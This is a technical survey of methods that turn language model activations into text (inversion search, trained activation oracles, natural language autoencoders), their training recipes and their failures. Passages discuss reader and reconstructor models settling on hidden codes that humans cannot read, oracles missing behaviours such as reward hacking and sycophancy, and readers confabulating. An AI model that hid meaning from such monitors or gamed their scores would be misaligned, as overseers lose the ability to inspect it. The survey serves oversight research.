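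Later work has mostly treated this as a privacy risk. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same system on newer commercial embeddings. With at most five rounds and a single candidate, it recovered 24.5% of short general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The search was much shorter and the texts were different, so the lower rates don't show that newer embeddings are safer.

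Perfect correction is of limited use for interpretation. An auditor usually has the transcript already, and a loop that converges on it only shows that the activation identifies its input. The close but inexact texts produced along the way may reveal more about what the model represents strongly.

### Training the proposer on the score

InversionView's generator never learns from the distances that the loop measures. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, use the measurement as a reward. Their generator, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, first learns to write texts from vectors in the usual supervised way. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for texts that bring the source model's activation, at any one token, close to the target direction v:

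score = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the source model's activation at token t. The target no longer has to come from a real input. It can be a sparse autoencoder feature or a steering vector.

On 400 activations from unseen passages, a single generated text per activation had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target, after subtracting the mean activation from both. The best of 64 reached 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The generated texts can also state what the input only implied. In one selected example, the passage mentioned a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph, and the generator wrote about a woman who "didn't speak of the war". For 28.4% of 102 such passages, at least one of eight generated texts named the unstated concept.

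### Where the loop fails

If the generator never proposes some group of equivalent inputs, the remaining texts have more in common than the full set would, and the activation appears to encode more than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for this in the addition task, where they could list all 810,000 inputs. For eight activations, every input within the threshold had a reasonable chance of appearing. Nobody can list all English sentences, however, and Luo and colleagues found their method reliable only for inputs of tens of tokens. Training on the score doesn't remove the problem. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that for 6.5% of 512 sparse autoencoder features, none of 64 generated texts activated the feature. A language model given examples from the corpus could write texts that did, so suitable texts existed. The failures were concentrated among rare features and features tied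 to position, such as places in lists and tables.

The distance measure can miss differences that change the model's answer. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), and the sign of the second number decides the answer while the first number has no effect. The vectors (10, −1) and (8, 1) are equally far away, at a relative distance of 0.20, but only (10, −1) changes the answer. A threshold just above 0.20 admits both, so the reading leaves out the sign of the second number. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that treating all dimensions equally may be a poor choice. One possible remedy is to measure distance separately in different parts of the space. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) presents a method for dividing the space into such parts without labels, although its divisions are still coarse.

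A search that optimizes only the score may also find strings that match the vector but mean nothing to a reader. Generators trained on ordinary text make this less likely. An independent language model assigned slightly higher probability to the texts from De Schamphelaere and colleagues than to the passages those texts were meant to match. But the researchers haven't tested how much training can raise the score before the text degrades. Their score also needs only one token to match, so the rest of a fluent text may be unrelated to the target.

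Even when the texts are good, someone still has to work out what they have in common. This is easy with a short list of possible answers. Given one generated text and ten candidate concepts for a steering vector, a language model judge picked the right concept 93.7% of the time. Open-ended description was much harder. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model describe sparse autoencoder features from the generated texts, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to identify new passages that activate the feature. This worked for 38% of the passages, compared with 71% using descriptions based on corpus examples. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the generated texts, because the reward favours the single best match over a range of equivalent inputs.

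### What checking each text gains

The source model processes every text that the loop keeps, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement of how close the text's activation is to the target. A natural language autoencoder's score instead depends on a second trained network, which may have flaws. A poor generator wastes samples, but it doesn't change the measured distance for any text. A small distance doesn't establish what the activation represents, which is why the character-counting study still needed its causal test.

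A text can also pass the check without mentioning the concept an auditor is looking for. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared their generator with the autoencoder on 92 factual prompts that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as "bear" in a question about the state-flag animal whose name rhymes with "chair". At least one of the generator's eight texts named the concept for 50.0% of the prompts. The autoencoder's descriptions, which were about four times as long, named it for 81.5%.

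## Training on questions with known answers

After a search for matching inputs, a person still has to work out what those inputs have in common. A builder can instead train the generator to answer questions about activations, using many activations paired with questions and correct answers. Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so the builder has to base the answers on something known, usually the text the source model was processing. Most of this method's weaknesses arise because the answers come from that known information rather than from the activation itself.

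### LatentQA's questions

In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues put an instruction, the *control*, before an ordinary user message, the *stimulus*. Without a control, the model answers most messages in its default style, which leaves little to ask about. In one example, the control is "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris," and the stimulus is a message from a user who is hesitant about setting ambitious goals and wants advice.

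OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the controls, expanded them into short dialogues, and then wrote questions and answers about each control. Some questions ask what the control is, and others ask what would follow from it in a new situation. The dataset contains 16,732 examples, of which 4,670 involve goals, 3,359 involve personas and 8,703 involve information given in the prompt.

The source model processes each dialogue, and the researchers record its activations from the control, from the stimulus, or from the stimulus and the reply. The residual stream at each position still contains traces of that position's own word, so a generator that always received activations from the control could copy the instruction and learn little else. Without those activations, it has to use what the source model's attention has carried from the control to later positions. Pan and colleagues found that generators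 trained on more naively built data often failed to generalise.

They also had o1 write replies, because a weaker model doesn't always follow the control. This makes the replies fit their labels better, but the source model then processes text it might never have written itself.

### One example, from prompt to loss

For the hubris example with the control left out, the generator's prompt consists of the activations from the user's message and the question "How will the model express itself when asked about past difficulties?" The dataset's answer is that the model should describe them "with a flair of superiority and ease". Training minimises the cross-entropy on the answer:

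loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, h, q)

The sum is over the tokens of the answer y, where h is the activations and q is the question. Suppose the answer is "The model should recount them with superiority and ease", with one token per word. The probabilities below are invented.

| Part of the answer | Loss from the question alone | Loss with the activations |
|---|---|---|
| "superiority" (probability 1%, then 20%) | 4.61 | 1.61 |
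| "ease" (probability 10%, then 30%) | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| The other seven words | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Total | 10.11 | 6.01 |

The activations reduce the loss by 4.1, all of it on two of the nine words. The generator can learn to predict the other seven from the question and the usual style of the answers.

Yes-or-no questions are more vulnerable to this shortcut. If 80% of the answers to a question are "no", a generator that ignores the activation and always gives "no" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 if it gives both answers equal probability. The loss therefore falls during training even though the generator has learned nothing about activations.

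The answer may also be a poor label. It came from o1, which had the control's text but no access to the activations. Since the user's message mentions no past difficulties, the source model has no obvious reason to represent how it would talk about them. The generator can infer this if the activations encode a boastful tone, but the loss rewards it for making "superiority" more likely even if they don't. Over the whole dataset, the loss is lowest when the generator assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the examples it can't tell apart. It therefore learns to guess a typical answer when it should say that it can't tell. Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train their oracle to express uncertainty and that it often answers when its confidence is low.

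The opposite error is also possible. In its summary of the Activation Oracle work, Anthropic gives the example of a source model that represents several things about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A reader trained to predict demographics might make that inference itself. Training would count the answer as correct, although it misreports what the source model had inferred.

A third weakness is the narrow range of questions. Every question in LatentQA is about a goal, a persona or some information in the prompt, so a generator can do well by finding an instruction and rephrasing it. This data would not teach it to read anything else, such as an intermediate result in a calculation.

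### What the first trained reader could do

Pan and colleagues tested whether their reader could identify a hidden persona. They instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in a system prompt, to pretend to be one of 25 people or characters, none of whom appeared in the reader's training data. The reader received only the activations from the user's messages, and GPT-4 matched the reader's answer to a name on the list. As a baseline, GPT-4 tried to identify the persona from the whole dialogue except the system prompt.

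The trained reader was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 on a mixed list of fictional characters, scientists and politicians, and 18.7 points more accurate on a list of scientists. The scientists are hard to distinguish by dialogue alone, since both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing might mention codebreaking. SelfIE, the untrained reader, was at least 76 points less accurate than the trained one on both lists.

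This is good evidence that the activations contain information missing from the visible dialogue. But the persona's name was in the hidden prompt, and the reader may have recovered it from there. The result could occur even if the source model had no richer representation of being Claude Shannon.

The reader also answered questions about six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. On average, it was 32.2 points more accurate than linear probes, although the probes were better at naming an athlete's position (75.9% versus 65.2%). The average gap is hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues took the probe results from *Patchscopes*, where the probes read activations from the older GPT-J. The generator may also have supplied some of the facts itself, as in the earlier test about Microsoft's chief executive.

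Accuracy rose steeply with model size. The reader with 1 billion parameters identified 30% of the personas on the mixed list and 12% of the scientists, while the one with 8 billion identified 100% and 92%. Each reader was a copy of its source model, so the larger readers may have had clearer activations to read and also been better at reading them. Loss on held-out questions also fell as Pan and colleagues increased the training data from a quarter of the dataset to all of it.

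### A broader mixture

Karvonen and colleagues kept the LatentQA questions and added two other tasks, for a total of about a million examples.

| Task | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA questions | 64,000 | Instructions and information in the prompt |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Predicting nearby tokens | 600,000 | The text itself |

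The classification questions cover sentiment, verb tense, whether a statement is true, and similar properties. Two-thirds of them come with a single activation, because a generator given activations from the whole text could reconstruct the text and classify that instead. The researchers take this activation from a random position among the last few tokens. When they always used the same position, the generator generalised poorly.

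For token prediction, the generator receives between one and 50 activations from web text or chatbot conversations, and has to write up to 50 tokens that came before or after them. (The maximum is 20 in the paper's main text and 50 in its appendix.) The activations never come from the tokens it has to write. This task needs no labels, so the amount of training data is limited only by the amount of text. It also explicitly trains the generator in text inversion, the recovery of the source model's input.

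Training on the full mixture took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues didn't tune the proportions of the three tasks in the mixture, so other proportions may work better.

### What more data and more variety changed

Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture by training oracles on LatentQA alone, on LatentQA with classification, and on all three tasks. The full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. For Claude Haiku 3.5, however, the mixtures did not clearly differ on open-ended questions about invented people, although the full mixture clearly beat LatentQA alone when the oracle only had to choose between two answers.

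Each added task also made the dataset larger, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a second experiment on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. One oracle trained only on questions. The other used 60% of its examples for token prediction, which left 160,000 questions. The second oracle did better on most tests, so variety helped even when it replaced directly relevant data. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

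The broader mixture also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. On one test with Gemma-2-9B, an oracle trained only on LatentQA scored 91% at its best learning rate and 65% at its second best. With the full mixture, scores changed little across most learning rates.

New training data can improve an oracle on one task and make it worse on others. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) replaced a newer training mixture by Choi and colleagues with data built for a model that monitors transcripts. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the oracle scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.950. It fell on the other four tests, and the average dropped from 0.849 to 0.817. This compares only two trained oracles, but it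 fits the expectation that training on one kind of question mostly teaches the skills needed to answer that kind.

The model that supplies the training activations also matters. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the same questions and training procedure with activations from either Qwen3-8B or copies of it fine-tuned to hint at a secret word. It reports blind spots for specific concepts in the trained generators. A likely reason is that a signal present in every training activation doesn't help the generator choose between answers, so the generator doesn't learn to use it. If an auditor's only available source model already has the unwanted behaviour, a generator trained on its activations may therefore miss that behaviour.

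### The case against the recipe

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe their attempts to use the released Qwen3 oracles for safety work. They asked an oracle 77 questions about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and a language model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. They also argue that many apparently good answers come from text inversion, which more than half of the training examples reward.

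To test this, they wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the source model wrote while working on both versions. Because the tokens were identical, the oracle could tell which version the model was working on only from the activations. It gave both members of the pair the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

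This result counts against the oracle, but the oracle may not be the only cause. If the model failed to detect a gap in the problem, its activations may not represent the gap at all. A probe trained on the same activations would help show whether they contain that information.

Jakkli and colleagues also found clear cases of the generator answering from the wording of the question. They asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the facts, and its training seems to have weakened Qwen's tendency to withhold them.

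Some of the criticism concerns how people use the oracles, not how they train them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases than in the others, with an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "no" can't fully explain the oracles' poor results, since Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUROC on their own sycophancy test and got only 0.60.

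The number of activations also mattered. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with 50.

### A revised recipe

Bauer and colleagues blame much of the vagueness on LatentQA. They think its questions often can't be answered from the activations, which encourages guessing. They also think the questions are about details of a prompt rather than the model's own reasoning.

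Their new questions start from reasoning that the source model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The generator receives activations only from the first part. Sonnet is instructed to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but could plausibly be answered from its activations. For instance, if the source model is about to discover an arithmetic mistake, Sonnet might ask what the model will correct.

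This makes text inversion less useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is in the activation. Sonnet works only from text, so its output is a guess about what the activations contain. The source model also chooses each token partly at random, so the first part of its reasoning may not determine the second part.

The researchers also replaced web text with the source model's own reasoning for token prediction, took activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and roughly doubled the injection strength. They evaluated the results on AObench, their own set of 11 tests, and adjusted the scores for chance.

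| Recipe | AObench score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 |
| New questions only | 0.310 |
| New text for token prediction only | 0.274 |
| All changes | 0.435 |

All these oracles trained on the same number of tokens. In a separate comparison, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 of Qwen3-8B added about 0.025, and using layers 21 to 25 together helped more. The full recipe also raised the specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205 and reduced hallucination.

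Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and put more weight on the oracle being easier to use. Part of the improvement may come from training on material closer to the test, since the new training questions and much of AObench both ask about a model's reasoning. In one early run, a model trained on the same objective but given the full preceding text instead of activations performed about as well as the oracle. The researchers don't consider that run strong evidence, but repeating it carefully would be more useful than another small increase on the benchmark.

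Their attempts to go further mostly failed. Training on narrow tasks matched the performance of linear probes but never clearly exceeded it. Training on preferred and rejected answers was unstable and often collapsed into near-identical outputs. Reinforcement learning, with a language model grading the answers, raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. They think the main obstacle is that the grader can't reliably distinguish good answers about an activation from bad ones.

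### Pretraining on tokens or on reconstruction

Labelled questions are scarce, so a builder may want to train the generator on unlabelled activations first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with readers built from Claude Opus 4.6. In the simpler one, PastLens, the generator receives one activation and must reproduce between one and 50 of the preceding tokens. The other is the reconstruction training used for natural language autoencoders. They then trained every reader on LatentQA's questions.

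The readers pretrained by reconstruction all did better than one trained on the questions without that pretraining, but more reinforcement learning didn't steadily improve them. The version from before any reinforcement learning, which had only learned to summarize the source text, sometimes did better than later ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to turn an unfamiliar vector into relevant English, which any activation-to-text task could teach.

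The PastLens readers fit that explanation, since they were often competitive with the others and needed less computation. But more pretraining wasn't always better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pretrained readers on between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, and on one test, CoT Hints, those pretrained on 2 and 3 million produced guesses at the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Training on LatentQA's questions had apparently not been enough to stop this. Small differences between the methods mean little, because rewording a question could change a score by about 10%.

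A builder can reduce this risk by mixing the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues train on token prediction and questions together. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle trained on one task after another forgot the earlier ones, and they recommend drawing at least 10% of the data at every stage from other tasks. They expect reconstruction to become a better form of pretraining than token prediction. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the reconstruction method, conclude that it isn't yet the most practical way to build a reader that answers questions.

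## Training by reconstructing the activation from the text

Training on questions requires a known answer for every example. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder avoids this requirement by having a second model, the *reconstructor*, try to rebuild the activation from the reader's description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reader's reward.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. Here, the code is a passage of English.

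### The reconstructor

The reader is the fine-tuned copy of the source model described earlier, with the activation in a placeholder slot. The reconstructor is another copy, but it keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. For Qwen2.5-7B, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, that means the first 20 of 28 layers. The reconstructor processes a fixed prompt that presents the description z as a summary of some text. A learned affine map then turns the vector at the prompt's last token, r(z), into the reconstruction:

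ĥ(z) = A · r(z) + b

As Šekrst and Geld explain, r(z) is the layer's state after processing a description, while the original activation h is its state at some position in the original text. The two kinds of vector occupy different regions of the same space, so the map is needed to carry one region into the other.

### The warm start

An untrained copy can't read a mid-network activation, so both models first go through supervised training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut text snippets off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the text up to that point. They trained the reader to write the description from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

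They prompt Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, rather than write an ordinary summary. The last feature must describe the very end of the snippet. For example, one snippet about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". In its description, Claude notes that the name "Joseon" is incomplete, that the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the text is written in the style of a formal chronicle.

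Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses, made from the text alone, introduce unknown biases. They tried to limit the biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, because ordinary text contains no AI assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess. They didn't study how well this worked.

### One training step

After the warm start, the two models train together to minimise the squared reconstruction error:

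loss = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The average is over activations from a large body of text and the descriptions that the reader samples for them. The researchers scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the error equals 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at right angles to the activation, and 4 for one pointing the opposite way. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use the negative of this error as the reward, which therefore runs from −4 to 0.

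The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as its input and the original activation as its target. The reader learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. The reader can't learn by regression because the error signal would have to pass back through a series of word choices, which can't change by small amounts.

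For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each description with the others in its group. A description's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, which is −0.45 in this invented group of four.

| Description | Error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
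| C | 0.35 | −0.35 | +0.10 |
| D | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.10 |

GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.079 here, giving −0.63, +0.63, +1.26 and −1.26. The update then raises the probability of descriptions B and C and lowers that of A and D. According to *some observations about nla explanations*, the readers for Claude models were trained with a different, undisclosed algorithm.

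Each advantage applies to a whole description. If description C contains a correct statement about a rabbit and an invented one about a white jacket, the update makes both more likely. The invented statement should become less common over many groups if it doesn't help the reconstructor, but this feedback is slow and noisy.

The actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which gives extra weight to improvements on descriptions that are already good. In the example, the advantages before scaling become −0.12, +0.10, +0.24 and −0.22, so C now counts for more than D. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the logarithm to soften the effect of a few unusually long activations in Gemma-3-27B. They now scale every activation to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for that purpose. Informal experiments suggest that removing it slows training but produces much better writing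 for the same quality of reconstruction.

The other detail is a penalty for drifting away from the warm-started reader:

objective = average reward − β · KL(current reader ‖ warm-started reader)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_now(z) / p_start(z)) over the descriptions that the current reader writes. β sets the strength of the penalty. A word whose probability has risen from 0.1% to 50% adds log 500, or about 6.2, to the log ratio, while a word whose probability hasn't changed adds nothing. The penalty therefore discourages the reader from filling its descriptions with words that the warm-started reader would almost never have used.

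### Fraction of variance explained

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. If predicting the mean gives an average error of 0.60 and the reconstructor gives 0.18, the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70. At a layer where activations vary more and the mean gives an error of 0.90, the same reconstruction error would give an FVE of 0.80. The same FVE can therefore correspond to different reconstruction errors in different models or layers.

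The measure compares vectors, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true or that the description covers 70% of what the source model represents.

In Anthropic's experiments, the FVE was typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that a trained reader and reconstructor also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the source model, with little loss of FVE.

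### More information, worse writing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested readers for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers. Scores improved as the FVE rose, but some gains were modest. For example, the Claude Opus 4.6 reader's score on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. They suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation or may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be too noisy to show a larger gain.

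The Opus reader had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. The source models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result is a reason to use FVE to track a single training run rather than to choose between readers.

A more demanding test suggests that the descriptions do become more specific. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They asked a judge model a question about the source text, giving it first the description of that text and then a description of a very similar text for which the answer is different. If the source is "Alice lent Bob a book", the replacement might come from "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that says only that someone lent a book is no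 more useful to the judge than its replacement.

After the warm start, the judge's probability for the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as high with the right description as with the replacement. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, it was about 3 to 11 times as high, depending on the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the writing also got steadily worse during training, which doesn't surprise them because nothing in the reward favours good writing. Lek and colleagues counted more defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, as the FVE rose. One of their source texts says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reader's description gives three different real names for him in one passage: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

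### Why a good reconstruction doesn't fix the meaning

All three invented names contain "ell", as "Grizzell" does, so the reconstructor may be able to use the resemblance even though every name is wrong. Nobody has tested this example, but it illustrates a general weakness of the loss, which rewards any text the reconstructor can turn back into the right vector.

Suppose a reader writes accurate descriptions z. Let c be a reversible recoding that swaps "rabbit" and "teapot" wherever they occur. A second reader could write c(z), and a second reconstructor could undo the swap before rebuilding the activation:

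ĥ₂(c(z)) = ĥ(z)

Both pairs of models have exactly the same loss, even though the second reader describes the carrot activation as a verse about a teapot. Only the warm start and the drift penalty favour the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï compares this to a signalling game, in which a signal means whatever the two players have settled on. Here, training the reader and reconstructor together sets the meanings, and the person who later reads the descriptions has no part in it.

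Hidden codes are a practical risk. In early experiments without the warm start, some of Anthropic's runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues haven't seen this with a warm start, but they think it would probably happen with enough further training.

To look for subtler codes, they altered finished descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. A code that depended on the exact wording or the order of the points should stop working after a paraphrase, a shuffle of the bullet points or a translation into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE more, but those changes also remove information, so the larger drop isn't evidence of a code.

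Denamganaï's test on a released reader supports the same conclusion. An unrelated model rewrote each description while preserving its meaning. The rewrites worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of a different activation did.

These tests provide good evidence against codes hidden in wording, order or spelling. They can't detect a reader that consistently writes "teapot" for "rabbit", because a paraphrase or a French translation would still be about a teapot. Testing for that requires changing the meaning of the descriptions at the start of training and checking whether training corrects the change.

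### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 robustness study cited by Lek and colleagues did this by changing what Claude wrote for the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B with 20,000 documents, a fifth of the usual number. Their normally trained reader reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for Anthropic's.

In a mild version of the test, every warm-start description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning eliminated this sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the descriptions. Carthage appeared in 9% of the reader's descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. This probably happened because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and remarks about Carthage used up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation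 from another.

But when false statements vary with the source text, the reconstructor can learn what they go with. For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make only false statements related to each text. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 split the finished readers' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and score each claim for truth, with partial credit. They call a claim *plausible* if it is true of the text, which doesn't establish that it is true of the activation.

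| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False descriptions | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Plausible claims are about eleven times as common in the normal reader's descriptions as in the other reader's, but the two reconstruct activations almost equally well, so the final FVE hardly reflects this difference. Reinforcement learning barely corrected the other reader's false start, and it made the normal reader less truthful.

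The false descriptions weren't entirely false, however, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when told to invent everything. The reconstruction may depend mostly on these words. *some observations about nla explanations* suggests that the paragraph about the last token matters most for reconstruction. Other results support this. Deleting that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs of a typical description has little effect. A reader that began with only the last paragraph of each description reached an FVE of 0.67.

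A commenter on the study asked what would happen if the warm start used the text's own last words instead of a description. One of the researchers then trained a reader to quote the last 64 tokens. It quoted poorly, and its FVE after the warm start was only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a normal reader. Reinforcement learning raised both to about 0.67. The quoting reader invented passages that often had the right topic or tone and the right last word. The researcher has limited confidence in this quick experiment, but it is another example of very different kinds of text reconstructing the activation about equally well.

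It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and the reader for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims about the text much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased with FVE in all three of their models, so the decline in truthfulness is not limited to one run. On current evidence, the meaning of a description comes largely from the warm start, so checking the warm-start examples deserves at least as much effort as raising the FVE.

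### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's closely related method is called *cycle-consistent activation oracles*. The name comes from machine translation, where translating a sentence into another language and back should return roughly the original.

Chalnev's reader and reconstructor are both LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, and the activation comes from the middle layer. The warm start uses about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction instead of Claude's summaries. The reader then trains for 4,000 steps. It writes four descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is the cosine between the original activation and the reconstruction. For vectors of length 1, this reward ranks descriptions in the same order as the squared error.

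Among 1,000 activations, the one closest to the reconstruction was the original 95.7% of the time. Chalnev's assessment is more cautious than Anthropic's. Chalnev considers the descriptions mostly guesses about the surrounding text and thinks the retrieval score mainly confirms that the cycle works. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the reader describes a Sarah who gives away marbles, which gets the structure right but the people and objects wrong.

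Chalnev attributes this to the reward. Because the reconstructor is a version of the source model, the easiest way to make it produce a similar activation is to show it similar text, so the perfect description would be a copy of the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do find some copied sentences in their descriptions. Their descriptions can't copy a whole source text, because they are limited to under 500 tokens and the source texts are longer.

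An arithmetic test shows that a reader can also fail to report information in an activation. Chalnev took activations from the end of expressions such as "4 * 7 =". The reader mostly produced common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12. A linear probe on the same activations predicted the first digit of the answer correctly every time on medium-difficulty problems.

### What squared error can't reward

Lek and colleagues found a limitation that would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. A description usually fits many possible activations. The best single guess points in the direction of their mean, μ(z), and its expected error is

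minimum error = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit a description, so some informative descriptions don't reduce it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. With no description, the mean is zero and the error is 2. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the other two cancel out, so the mean and the error stay the same. The description "north or east" also rules out half, but its mean has a length of 0.71, and the error falls to 0.59. Training therefore rewards the reader for writing the second kind of description but not the first.

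Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor recover the original from both the noisy vector and the description. If the noisy vector lies halfway between north and east, the description "east or west" rules out north, so it now earns a reward. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller rise in unsupported claims and fewer writing defects than ordinary reconstruction training. The researchers acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported statements, because it doesn't compare the description with the source text.

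### Changes to the recipe

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tried four changes on Qwen3-8B. Their original reader receives one activation from layer 24 and trains for 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Change | How it works | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | The reader receives activations from layers 8 to 35 | More sensitive to information in early layers |
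| Earlier positions | One extra vector averages the preceding activations, with learned attention weights | Better at dating old books |
| Reward for true claims | A judge model scores descriptions in 50 extra steps at the end | Claims about the text more accurate, but injected concepts detected less often |
| Averaged activations | A quarter of training examples use averages over 4 to 256 positions | Better at reading long stretches of text at once |

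Even with more layers as input, the reconstructor rebuilds only layer 24, because having it rebuild others brought no clear benefit. Bazzani and Mossing combined the first three changes in one reader, which beat the original on most of their tests.

The effect of rewarding true claims depends on when in training the reward is used. Claude Opus 4.8 scores each description from 1 to 9 against the text and several sampled continuations, and the researchers add 0.0213 × (score − 5) / 4 to the reward. When they did this throughout training, false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vague. For example, a description of a Korean language event that wrongly named particular universities became one of an academic event at a "likely university setting". When they did this only for the last fifty steps, accuracy improved and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer.

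Their tests are closer than reconstruction to what an auditor needs. In one group of tests, the task is to infer a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the reader's descriptions than from the documents. The descriptions therefore brought out knowledge that the model had but didn't use when asked directly. This advantage may be limited to weaker models, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone.

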